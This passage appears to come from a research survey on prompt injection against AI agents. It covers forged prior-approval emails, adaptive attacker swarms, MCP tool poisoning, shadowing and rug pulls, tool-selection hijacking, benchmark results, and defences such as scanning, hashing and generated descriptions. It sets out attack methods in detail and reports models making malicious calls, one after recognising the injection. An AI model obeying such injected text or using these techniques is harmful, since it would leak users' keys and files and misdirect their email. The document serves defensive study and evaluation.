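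### When the context itself is false

The instruction hierarchy covers how a model should treat an order from a third party, but it helps less when the third party claims that the user has already given the order. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian analyse such claims with *contextual integrity*, a theory of privacy in which a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. For example, a patient's test result may properly go to a doctor but not to an employer. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is and under what authority it is shared. An attacker succeeds by making a false claim about one of these factors that, if true, would make the action appropriate.

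They describe their argument against fixed policies, covered in the previous section, as informal. An appendix proves a narrower result. Suppose a genuine email and a fraudulent one look identical to the agent, even after every check it can make. It must then act on both with the same probability *p*:

```
Chance of acting on the fraudulent email = p
Chance of refusing the genuine email     = 1 − p
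Sum of the two error rates               = 1
```

If training lowers *p*, the chance that the agent complies, from 50% to 5%, the agent will refuse 95% of the genuine requests of this kind. For these requests, more training can only make the agent follow fewer injected instructions by making it refuse more genuine ones. The theorem does not show that such indistinguishable pairs exist in every system, and a trustworthy check on the approval would let the agent tell them apart.

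The experiments suggest that convincing false contexts are easy to write. The target was an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had not authorized it to send anything. Fixed emails claiming prior approval made it send a reply in 0.67% of cases. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then had another instance of Sonnet 4.6 rewrite the emails using feedback on each failure. This attacker had three runs of up to 15 emails in each of 150 scenarios. At least one email worked in 96.7% of scenarios, which is the success rate given in the previous section. The attacker's first email already worked 61.4% of the time, so repetition does not explain most of this success.

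The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it lower in the thread. In one case, the assistant recognized the original email as an injection, but when the same claim appeared in a forged quotation, it treated the words as the user's own. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

The test favoured the attacker in two ways. The attacker could read the assistant's standing instructions, and those instructions told the assistant to act directly instead of asking the user. A program could also easily expose the forgery by searching the user's sent mail for the quoted message.

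Agents can also misjudge authority with no attacker involved. In another test, a colleague's email made two requests. The agent was allowed to carry out one but not the other, which was to send a message to someone outside the organization. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added a sentence saying that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Some of what looks like poor resistance to injected instructions is therefore due to unclear permissions.

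### Attackers who adapt

Attackers can study a defence once it is released, so testing it only against older attacks makes it look stronger than it is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) makes this point and tests twelve defences against injections and jailbreaks. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the twelve. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack method. As in AutoDojo, a language model keeps rewriting the attack, but it sees the target's responses as well as the scores.

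Adaptive attacks have since become more efficient. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents PIMiner, which stores strategies that worked on earlier targets and needs only about ten tries per case. It succeeded in 40.0% of 30 AgentDojo cases against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 86.7% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models from 2025.

Newer models resist handwritten attacks much better. In June 2026, *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) recreated techniques from recent attack papers, based on their descriptions, and tested them on browser agents. None of 140 attacks on multi-step tasks worked against Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. That count excludes a banking task that had produced two apparent successes but whose correct answer changed during the experiment. Sonnet 4.6 resisted even when its standing instructions told it to follow any instructions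 on the page, so its resistance came from training rather than a careful prompt.

Zero successes in 140 attempts are consistent with a true success rate of up to 2.6%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would have about a 93% chance of at least one success. Some of the attacks were also weak tests, because an agent that gets stuck on its task may never reach the attacker's goal. In one batch of 40 attacks, only 28 were on tasks that the agent could complete without an attack.

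The same two models were far more vulnerable as coding agents. Saban's other test hid instructions in *skill files*, documents that tell an agent how to do a certain kind of work. The most effective method succeeded in 40 of 40 runs against Sonnet 4.6 and in 79 of 100 against GPT-5.4. Averaged over all methods, the success rates were 33.3% for Sonnet 4.6 and 66.8% for GPT-5.4. Saban concludes that developers have hardened their models mainly for the browser, where most attack research has taken place. However, agents should normally follow a skill file but have no general reason to obey a web page, which complicates the comparison.

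Other encouraging results come from the contest whose scenarios OpenAI used for GPT-Red. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff from Gray Swan AI, several leading developers and the British and American government institutes for AI security, reported its results in March. In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) reports that the 464 participants made over 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and that every model failed against at least one. Kurakin and colleagues report that by the autumn, these attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time when replayed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. GPT-5.6 resisted all the replayed attacks.

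A replayed attack cannot adapt, however, and even a trained attacker can look harmless if its training never gets started. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, used reinforcement learning on a small attacking model with 4 billion parameters. This method has the model write a group of attacks on the same case and compares successes with failures. If each attack succeeds with probability *s*, the chance that a group of *K* contains both is:

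```
1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K
```

With *s* at 0.1% and groups of ten, the attacker could learn from only about 1% of groups. Against GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, the two cheaper versions of GPT-5.6, the untrained attacker never succeeded, so it never improved. A developer who stopped testing at that point would have recorded an attack success rate of 0%.

Yin and colleagues instead trained the attacker on the weaker GPT-5-nano, then on Luna and finally on Terra, so that it always had some successes to learn from. With ten tries per case, it succeeded in 93.8% of cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra. Without the Luna stage, it succeeded in only 1.6% of cases against Terra. It also succeeded in 47.3% of cases against GPT-6 Luna, a model it had never trained on. A fixed standard attack failed every time against all three.

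### Google DeepMind's attacker swarm

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked in November 2026 whether the near-perfect contest scores meant that training had solved the problem. They built 100 scenarios in which the attacker wants one harmless tool call unrelated to the user's task. In one, a user books a tutoring session, and text in the booking tool's result tries to make the agent record a set of blood pressure readings. An attack counted as a success only if the agent called the right tool with all the right numbers and almost exactly the right text.

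The goals were deliberately harmless, so the tests measured only whether the model follows instructions from the wrong source. If the goal were harmful, such as deleting files, a model might refuse because it recognizes the danger, even if it had mistaken the attacker's text for a real instruction. The success rates may therefore be higher than they would be for openly harmful goals, although an attacker could sometimes combine harmless steps to cause harm.

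The attacker was a swarm of 16 agents in eight teams. Each agent could test 20 attacks, which made 320 in all. The agents read one another's best attempts and left notes on a shared board, and each team started with a strategy that had worked on an older Gemini model. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the target resisted every attack:

| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 tries |
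|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

The only attacker that succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon was another copy of Gemini 4 Argon. A test with a weaker attacker would have given it a perfect score, much as the untrained attacker did for GPT-5.6 Terra. The three open-weight models at the bottom of the table resisted almost no attacks, though they do well on ordinary tests of ability.

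Argon had an advantage as an attacker partly because it was good at making the unwanted call look like a necessary step in the user's task. It also found wordings that aroused less suspicion. Both techniques depend on text that resembles legitimate context, as the third premise of the pessimistic argument predicts.

Attackers can succeed even more often than these figures show. When the swarm started without any strategies but added each successful one to its list as it moved through the scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in only 5% of them, down from 34%. A wide search can also miss a good method. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker was restricted to one technique, imitating the structure of the conversation.

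The swarm attacked the Gemini models without the extra protections that Google normally runs around them. Kurakin and colleagues left those protections on in a smaller test, where GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with 25 tries per scenario and succeeded in six of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. Flash, the weakest Gemini in the table, did far better in this test than against the swarm, but the goals, the attacker and the number of tries also differed, so the protections may explain only part of the improvement.

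### Repeated attempts and the developers' own figures

An attacker who can send one malicious email can usually send a hundred. If an attack has a 1% chance of success on each try, it has about a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent tries (1 − 0.99^100). Real attempts are rarely independent, so this formula can be far off. The next table compares its predictions with measurements by Yin and colleagues and with Anthropic's results, reported by VentureBeat, for Claude Opus 4.6 using a graphical interface without safeguards.

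| Target | Success per try | Tries | Predicted success in at least one try | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.3% | 10 | 87% | 45.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21.4% | 10 | 91% | 47.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula overestimates the success rate of repeated attacks because some cases are much easier than others. If an attack always worked in half of all cases and never in the rest, it would succeed in 50% of cases on the first try and still only 50% after a thousand tries. But an adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so later tries can succeed more often than the first. Testers can therefore measure the risk from 200 attempts reliably only by making 200 attempts.

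Developers publish some of these figures in *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany new models. The figures differ greatly by setting. Even with its safeguards on, Opus 4.6 failed by the 200th try in 57.1% of cases with the graphical interface, but it withstood all 200 tries in a restricted coding environment. According to Saban, Anthropic reported that in browser tests that gave the attacker several tries, attacks succeeded in 49.36% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.29% against Sonnet 4.6.

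OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, show a similar split. Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks through chat but more often on those that arrived through tools, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The security company NeuralTrust quotes robustness scores of 1.000 for connectors to outside services and 0.910 for general function calls. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks much better than Sol did, but this is weak evidence about its resistance to injections hidden in a web page.

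In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection test by Gray Swan. For its sister model Fable 5, Digital Applied (2026) quotes an attack success rate of 0.41% in coding, against 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8, when adaptive attackers had 200 tries per scenario. How safe that is depends on whether the percentage counts scenarios or individual tries. If attackers succeeded in 0.41% of scenarios within 200 tries, the model was very hard to attack. If 0.41% of individual tries succeeded, and the tries were independent and equally likely to work, an attacker with 200 tries would have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

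## Malicious instructions in tool descriptions

An instruction hidden in a tool description can reach the model before the agent calls the tool, whereas one hidden in a tool result reaches it only afterward. The description normally enters the model's input when the host lists a server's tools, and the model then reads it with every request, even if it never calls that tool. Tool search reduces the model's exposure to these descriptions.

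Two security companies drew attention to this weakness in April 2025. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the name "tool poisoning". Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* called it "line jumping" because the attack takes effect before the checks that MCP places on tool calls. MCP asks for the user's consent before a tool runs, but a description can influence the model without its tool running. MCP also keeps servers separate, but a description from one server can change how the model uses another server's tools.

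Trail of Bits tested a tool description containing the claim that the user's computer runs an invented operating system on which every command needs a certain prefix. The prefix is itself a command that lets any account on the computer read and change the user's files. Claude Desktop and the other applications the company tested added the prefix to commands they ran through other tools.

### Tool poisoning, shadowing and rug pulls

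*Tool poisoning* is indirect prompt injection delivered through a tool's description or other metadata, such as the notes on its arguments. *Shadowing* is tool poisoning in which one tool's description changes how the model uses another tool. In a *rug pull*, the provider changes a tool's description after the user has approved the tool, and the new description can contain any kind of poisoning.

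Suppose the user in the Paris example also connects a calculator from an unknown provider:

| Stage | Tool poisoning | Shadowing | Rug pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1: the calculator's description | Tells the model to copy a private file into an extra argument | Gives a stranger's address as the one to use for all email | Describes a calculator |
| Day 1: approval | The user sees a short summary and approves | The user sees a short summary and approves | The user reads the full description and approves |
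| Day 7: before the request | Nothing changes | Nothing changes | The provider adds the instruction to copy the private file |
| Day 7: the request | "What is 12 + 12?" | "Email Bob the temperature" | "What is 12 + 12?" |
| Day 7: the model's action | Reads the file and passes it to the calculator | Calls `send_email` with the stranger's address | Reads the file and passes it to the calculator |

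In the shadowing case, the calculator never runs. A log of the agent's calls would list only the weather and email tools, neither of which is malicious, and the only sign of the attack would be the recipient's address.

Invariant Labs tested tool poisoning and shadowing on the coding agent Cursor. In the first experiment, a tool for adding two numbers had an extra argument for a note. Following the tool's description, Cursor read the user's SSH key, which gives access to other computers, and a file that can hold the credentials for other MCP servers. It passed both to the tool in the note. The description also told the model to explain the mathematics of addition and not to mention the files. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog hid the key. In the second experiment, a poisoned tool made Cursor send every email to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient.

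Rug pulls have a precedent in ordinary software packages, whose owners can publish a harmless version and add malicious code later. The seven-day interval in the table comes from an example quoted by Willison (2025). In it, a user approves a safe-looking tool on day 1, and by day 7 the tool is diverting the user's API keys (passwords that programs use) to an attacker.

### MCPTox and MCP-ITP

These demonstrations did not measure how often such attacks work. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. It reports 1,348 test cases in total, although its breakdown by attack type adds up to 1,497. Each case adds one poisoned tool to a real server's list and gives the model an ordinary request.

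MCPTox counts an attack as successful only if the model calls a legitimate tool to do what the attacker wants. Calling the poisoned tool counts as a failure because such a call is easier to notice. These calls made up 18.9% of the failures, and in real use they would have run the attacker's code. However, the benchmark records the calls that the model writes and does not check whether they do any harm.

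| Attack | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| The description changes an argument in a call to another tool | An email goes to a different address | 46.7% |
| The tool imitates a common function, and a request for that function sets off a different call | A question about the time makes the model read a private key | 36.7% |
| The tool poses as a background rule | A "security check" makes the model read a private key before any work on files | 26.7% |

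The most successful attack changed only one argument in a tool call. Wang and colleagues suggest that this change is harder for a model to detect because the call itself still matches what the user asked for.

Across 20 model settings, attacks succeeded in 36.5% of cases with a valid response. The often-quoted 72.8% is the rate for o1-mini, the most vulnerable model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still in under 3% of cases. Most attacks that failed did so because the model ignored the instruction.

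The researchers also took malicious instructions that InjecAgent had placed in tool results and put them in tool descriptions. On a small Qwen model, these instructions succeeded at most 0.1% of the time. They named an action but didn't say when to take it. The same words in a tool result are the latest thing the model has read, but in a description they are among dozens of other standing notes. Effective poisoned descriptions also state when to act and give a plausible reason. This helps explain why Sakib and colleagues found that models changed rank when the same text moved from a result to a description.

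*MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates the writing of malicious tool descriptions. One language model drafts several versions, a second tests them on sample requests, and a third judges whether they look malicious. The first model then uses the test results and judgments to revise its drafts, for up to three rounds. The finished text typically resembles a compliance policy that requires the agent to call a certain tool before doing its work.

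MCP-ITP defines success much as MCPTox does. The agent must call a legitimate tool that the attacker chose instead of the one the request needed, without calling the poisoned tool. On 548 MCPTox cases, the automatically generated descriptions had success rates more than ten percentage points higher than the handwritten ones in eight of 12 model settings. The rate rose from 44.8% to 78.4% for DeepSeek-V3, but only from 46.0% to 47.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

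The highest figure, 84.2% for GPT-3.5-turbo, warrants some caution. Li and colleagues measured 48.2% for the same model with the handwritten descriptions, while MCPTox had reported between 1.2% and 6.8% on this type of attack. The two papers' baselines are much closer for most of the other models, so the GPT-3.5-turbo runs probably differed in some way.

Both papers conclude that more capable models are often easier to attack, since they follow instructions better. Qwen3-32B's attack success rate on MCPTox rose from 23.7% to 58.5% with reasoning switched on. But the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer results only partly support the conclusion.

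### A test of frameworks as well as models

MCPTox varies the model but not the agent framework, so it could not show whether frameworks offer any protection. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) varied both. Shaikh and Montaruli work at the software company Dynatrace and presented it at a security workshop in November 2026. The study covered 9,720 combinations of 12 frameworks, 18 models and 45 attack scenarios. One of the 12 is OpenAI's API without a framework, included for comparison.

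In each run, the agent connected to an honest server with five tools for handling files and web requests, and to a malicious server with poisoned metadata. The agent also had access to a folder containing a planted secret. The user's request was harmless. In one scenario, a description contained an instruction for the model to send the contents of a settings file to an outside address "for compliance logging".

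Of the 45 scenarios, 26 put the instruction in a tool's main description. The others put it elsewhere, such as in the notes on arguments or the tool's results, so the overall success rate doesn't measure poisoned descriptions alone.

#### Two checks and three levels of evidence

One check looked for the attacker's address or the secret in the arguments of every call the framework sent to a tool, and for reads of the planted file. The other checked whether a decoy web server at the attacker's address had logged any requests during the run. An attack counted as successful if either check found something, which happened in 2,113 of 9,215 valid runs (22.9%).

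| Strongest evidence | Runs | Share of successes | Share of valid runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework sent a call that served the attack | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |
| A request reached the decoy server without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The secret reached the decoy server | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |

So the study confirmed theft of the secret in about one run in 36. The true share could well be higher, because 1,067 of the runs in the first row called one of the malicious server's own tools. In the experiment those tools only recorded the call, so no request reached the decoy, but a real attacker would have received whatever the call contained. Another 290 runs in that row only read the planted file, which violated the user's instructions but did not by itself leak anything.

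The results were stable across two full runs. The overall rates were within 0.1 percentage points of each other, and 93.5% of individual combinations had the same outcome both times. The authors also checked 1,259 transcripts by hand.

#### Differences between models

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
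| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models resisted malicious instructions far better than its older ones, while Mistral's newer and larger model did worse than its predecessor. Greater ability therefore doesn't reliably make a model more or less resistant. Shaikh and Montaruli think each company's investment in safety training most likely explains the difference.

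Claude Opus 4.8 recognised many of the attacks, since it cited the poisoned description in 223 refusals. But in four of Claude Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the malicious call anyway.

DeepSeek-R1's low rate may reflect difficulty using the tools rather than resistance to the attack. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how often each model could finish the user's task with no attack present, so a model that struggled to use the tools at all would look secure in their results. In MCPTox, DeepSeek-R1 was among the most vulnerable models, at 70.9%.

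The figure for Claude Fable 5 is based on two successes in 465 valid runs. It excludes 68 runs that ended in an error because the provider's content filter blocked the response. Counting the blocked runs as successes would raise the rate to 13.5%, but it makes more sense to treat them as failed attacks.

#### Differences between frameworks

Shaikh and Montaruli read each framework's code to find where a tool's description enters the model's input, and found no intentional defence against poisoned descriptions in any of them. Attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time in nine of the 12, including the bare OpenAI API at 25.3%. The differences among the nine were not statistically significant (p = 0.91), although Shaikh and Montaruli treat the test as descriptive only because all the frameworks faced the same models and scenarios. The choice of framework could still matter for a single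 model. The success rate against Llama 4 Maverick varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine.

Three frameworks stood apart for reasons unrelated to security:

- AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing call that the attack needed, although the model still wrote it.
- Pydantic AI (16.6%) refuses to load two tools with the same name. This blocked 14 scenarios in which the malicious server copied an honest tool's name. Without the 250 runs affected, its rate would be 25.0%, the same as the rest.
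- smolagents (34.4%) shows tools to the model as Python code, which the authors think bypasses safety training based on the usual format.

Five frameworks, including LangChain and smolagents, would have failed or dropped one tool when two had the same name. To keep the test running, the researchers' own code merged the tool lists and kept the malicious version, so part of these frameworks' vulnerability in the 14 scenarios comes from the test set-up.

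#### Limitations

The study covered 12 of roughly 50 frameworks that support MCP, chosen by number of downloads, and all tests ran in July 2026. Eight of the model names don't specify a fixed version, so a later test might reach an updated model. Each run consisted of a single user request, so long conversations were not tested. The checks covered data theft, but not altered data or disabled systems.

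They also point out that every model faced the same scenarios, taken from published attacks, so a model could have seen similar text in training. Because the attacks were fixed, Fable 5's 0.4% does not estimate how it would fare against an attacker who keeps revising the description.

### Scanning descriptions

Software could inspect each description before the model reads it. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that looks for phrases typical of instructions, for encoded text and for descriptions longer than 500 characters. The scanner rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios (44.4%) but also flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions from public servers (7.2%).

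The search for instructions accounted for every detection, and the other two checks added only false alarms. Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that mentioned another tool for a good reason, such as advising the model to use a newer one instead. At a rate of 7.2%, an agent with 58 tools, like the one in Anthropic's tool search example, would have about four false alarms.

The scanner missed instructions in languages other than English, instructions worded as company policy, and anything outside the tool description. Attacks in Chinese or German that presented the theft as a compliance step succeeded in 66.0% of runs, so some attacks that a simple English-language filter misses are also among the most effective.

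Li and colleagues designed their descriptions to evade detectors that use a language model, which should catch more because they can read for meaning. In tests with o1-mini, one detector flagged 77.4% of MCPTox's handwritten tools but only 31.4% of the automated ones. Another flagged 17.2% and 1.0%, respectively. Detection improved when the detector used a stronger model, which Li and colleagues list as a limitation of their attack.

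### Fixing descriptions by hash and signing them

Invariant Labs and Trail of Bits recommend checking whether a tool's description has changed, which engineers call *pinning*. When the user approves a tool, the client computes a *hash* of its description, a short string that changes if even one character of the description does. Each time the server sends its list of tools, the client computes a new hash and compares it with the old one. If they differ, the client blocks the tool or asks the user to approve it again.

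Pinning reveals a rug pull without requiring software to judge what a description means. The client has to keep the hashes between sessions, because the frameworks in Shaikh and Montaruli's study request the tool list at most once per session. None of them compares successive lists.

A hash doesn't protect against a tool description that was malicious from the start. The hash changes whether an edit corrects a spelling mistake or adds a malicious instruction, so users of a frequently updated server will learn to click "approve" out of habit. The provider can also change the tool's code to return false results without changing the description, and the hash will still match.

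With *signed definitions*, the provider signs each tool definition with a secret key so that the client can verify who published it and that nobody else has altered it. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such proposal, ETDI, which combines tool definitions with OAuth, a common standard for granting limited access, and with rules on what each tool may do. ETDI is meant to prevent rug pulls and *tool squatting*, in which an attacker takes a name that users associate with someone else's tool.

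A signature would expose a description written by an impostor or changed by an intruder without the key. The calculator's provider could still sign a poisoned description, because a signature verifies where the text came from but not whether it is malicious. Its value depends on someone deciding which providers to trust.

### Writing the description from the code

TRUSTDESC, by Ye and colleagues, discards the provider's description and generates a new one from the tool's source code. For example, a calculator's code contains nothing about email, so an accurate description of it would not mention email.

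First, the system isolates the code that the tool can run. For example, a search tool for research papers shares code that can filter by year, but the tool never uses that option, so the system removes the filter before a language model can describe it as a feature. The system also deletes the programmer's comments and shortens all names to 20 characters, since an attacker could hide persuasive text in either. A language model then writes the description from the remaining code.

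Finally, an agent tests the claims by using the tool. In one case, the model had written that a spreadsheet tool adds a missing equals sign to the start of a formula. The agent tried a formula without the sign and got an error, so the system corrected the description.

Ye and colleagues evaluated TRUSTDESC on 52 tools from 12 servers. An agent completed 84.1% of 208 tasks with the original tool descriptions and averaged 87.7% with the ones TRUSTDESC generated, partly because many of the originals were poor. Seven tools had no description of their arguments. Generating a description with Gemini 3 Flash cost $0.013 and took 26 seconds. The researchers also collected seven published attacks, and none of the malicious or misleading wording remained in the generated descriptions.

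Seven attacks are a small sample, and the method assumes that the source code is available and does nothing malicious. Ye and colleagues leave checking for malicious code to malware scanners. When a server runs on the provider's computers, users usually can't inspect the code or confirm that the server is running it. The researchers dropped eight of the 20 servers they first sampled because those servers were remote or required a paid account. Where both assumptions hold, TRUSTDESC deals with both poisoning and shadowing, and a rug pull has no effect unless the provider also changes the code.

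### Who should check

Before publishing, Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations. All five were rejected, for reasons that the paper quotes:

| Recipient | Subject of the report | Reason for rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Authenticity of data from servers | The library should pass on what the server provides |
| LangChain | Missing checks on the format of tool arguments | The code works as intended |
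| Microsoft, for AutoGen | Changes to a tool's definition | The attacker must already control a server, and the documentation describes servers as trusted |
| The maintainers of MCP's software kit | Rug pulls | The host should review tool calls |
| deepset, for Haystack | Tool poisoning | Users should vet outside servers as they would any outside service |

AutoGen was not one of the frameworks in the experiment. AG2, which was, is an independent project that grew out of it.

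The vendors have a reasonable case. A local MCP server is a program that runs on the user's computer, often with the user's own permissions. If it is malicious, it can usually read the SSH key directly, without persuading a model to do it. On this view, a poisoned description is a minor symptom of having installed malware, and the remedy is to be careful about what one installs. LangChain can also argue that a general-purpose library cannot know which instructions an application wants. It replied that the library "is not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". The scanner missed more than half of the scenarios and flagged harmless tools, which gives LangChain's position some support.

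The MCP maintainers add that a client should not rely on the server to announce a rug pull, because the attacker controls the announcement. They say protection should come from "host-side review of tool calls", which would apply no matter how the malicious instruction reached the model.

Shaikh and Montaruli reply that, contrary to this account, people install servers from public registries and packages or copy them from shared configuration files, often without any vetting. They call the result an "accountability vacuum", in which the protocol, the framework and the application each rely on another layer to handle the problem. In practice, that leaves only the model as a defence. The models tested ranged from almost complete resistance to failing about half the time, and no model provider guarantees a level of resistance in its contracts.

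The comparison with malware also fails for remote servers. A calculator that runs on its provider's computers cannot read the user's files directly, but a poisoned description can give it a way to reach them through the agent's file tool. A user who trusts the provider to add numbers has not also agreed to let it choose who receives their email.

Huang and colleagues provided some evidence on how well hosts review calls in November 2025, when they tried four tool poisoning attacks on seven applications, including Claude Desktop, Cursor and Claude Code. Of the 28 combinations, they rated 16 safe, seven partly safe and five unsafe. Cursor was unsafe in all four tests. Five of the applications did not check tool descriptions when the user added a tool, and the other two checked them only partially.

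Much of the safety in those tests came from the model. The attempts to steal files through Claude Desktop and Continue failed because Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused; neither application had screened the description. The applications did not all use the same model, so the study cannot fully separate the model's effect from the application's.

Approval dialogs were a weak point. Claude Desktop and Cline displayed every argument of a call, but the user had to scroll sideways to see all of a long one, so a stolen key could be out of view. Trail of Bits had already warned that many coding agents let users turn off approval, and that people often ask for help with commands they don't understand well enough to judge. A user could easily notice a stranger's address in an email to Bob if the dialog shows it clearly, but is much less likely to notice a harmful prefix in an unfamiliar command.

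The vendors' position is strongest on scanning, because any check has to interpret what a description means and will sometimes be wrong. It is weaker on rug pulls, because a framework or host can detect a changed description with a few lines of code, without interpreting the text, and let the user or the application decide what to do. Pydantic AI's rule against duplicate names is just as simple, and it stopped 14 of the 45 scenarios without checking the descriptions.

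## Influencing which tool the model chooses

In a *tool-selection attack*, a provider words a tool's name or description so that the model chooses it over tools from honest providers. Unlike a poisoned description, the text doesn't have to contain an instruction, and it may be entirely true. In the Paris example, "Returns the current temperature in a city" might become "A reliable choice for accurate temperatures in any city". The model then calls the attacker's tool because it looks like the best one.

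Training a model to ignore unauthorized orders does little against this. The user wants the model to pick the most suitable tool, so it has to read and compare the tools' descriptions.

### Reaching the shortlist and winning the choice

With a large library, software makes a shortlist before the model chooses, as in tool search. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, study shortlists of the tools whose descriptions are closest in meaning to the request. An attacker has to win both steps:

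```
P(attacker's tool chosen) = P(on the shortlist)
                            × P(chosen, if on the shortlist)
```

Their attack, ToolHijacker, uses a separate piece of text for each step. One piece resembles the requests that users make, which gets the tool onto the shortlist. The other persuades the model to choose it. The researchers tested the pieces on one task, with GPT-4o choosing from a shortlist of five:

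| Text in the description | Reached the shortlist | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Both pieces | 100% | 99% |
| Only the text that resembles requests | 100% | 5% |
| Only the persuasive text | 65% | 63% |

When the persuasive text reached the shortlist, it worked about 97% of the time (63 ÷ 65), so most of the attack's failures without the other piece happened at retrieval.

An attacker can also succeed by targeting only the retrieval step, which shortlists tools for the model. In *ToolFlood* (2026), the attacker's tools fill the entire shortlist, so the model cannot choose a legitimate tool, however good its judgement.

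### How much the attacker has to know

*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who provides a tool in a marketplace, can read every rival's description, and receives usage statistics and a sample of users' requests. A language model proposes a new name and description for the tool, checks how often agents picked it, and tries again for up to ten rounds.

The researchers tested ten tasks, such as weather forecasting, with five equivalent tools and 100 requests for each. An unaltered tool received about 20% of the calls. After the attack, the average share ranged from 34% on Llama 3.1 to 82% on DeepSeek. These figures are from the best of the ten rounds, so they slightly overstate the attack's effect. An attacker who could not see the requests or the rival tools still reached about 60%, compared with about 80% for one who could.

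Sneh and colleagues also tried a fixed promotional text, which called the tool the most effective for its purpose and claimed that OpenAI and over 100,000 users trusted it. This text beat ToolTweak on five of the six models, so ToolTweak's extra effort was often unnecessary. On Grok 3 Mini, the tool with the fixed text received 89.5% of the calls.

In ToolHijacker, the attacker cannot see or query any part of the target system. The attacker builds a stand-in for it from other models, sample tools and five invented requests, revises the malicious tool's description until the attack works on the stand-in, and then publishes the tool. Shi and colleagues tested seven tasks in each of two libraries, with 100 requests per task. GPT-4o chose the malicious tool 96.4% of the time in a library with 199 benign tools and 85.1% of the time in one with 9,650. In the larger library, a single malicious tool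 still ranked in the top five for at least 95% of requests.

ToolHijacker's wording is not subtle, however. Dai, Sun and Tao (2026), in *Spoofing the Toolbox*, print one of its descriptions, which includes the words "always choose". That makes it partly a poisoned description of the kind covered in the previous section. Their own attacker has equally little access but wants a description that neither people nor software will suspect. It works as follows:

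1. A small language model writes ten versions of an honest tool's description and adds a phrase urging selection to eight of them.
2. A stand-in agent, running on Llama 3.3 70B, receives a request and a set of tools that includes both the honest tool and the malicious copy. It picks one.
3. The small model sees which versions won and which lost, along with each version's *perplexity*, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. It then revises them, making larger changes after repeated failures and smaller ones after a success.
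4. The attacker keeps the winning version with the lowest perplexity, which is usually the most natural.

This takes about four and a half minutes per task. One finished description is similar to the original except for added claims that the tool is "a reliable option" and ensures precision.

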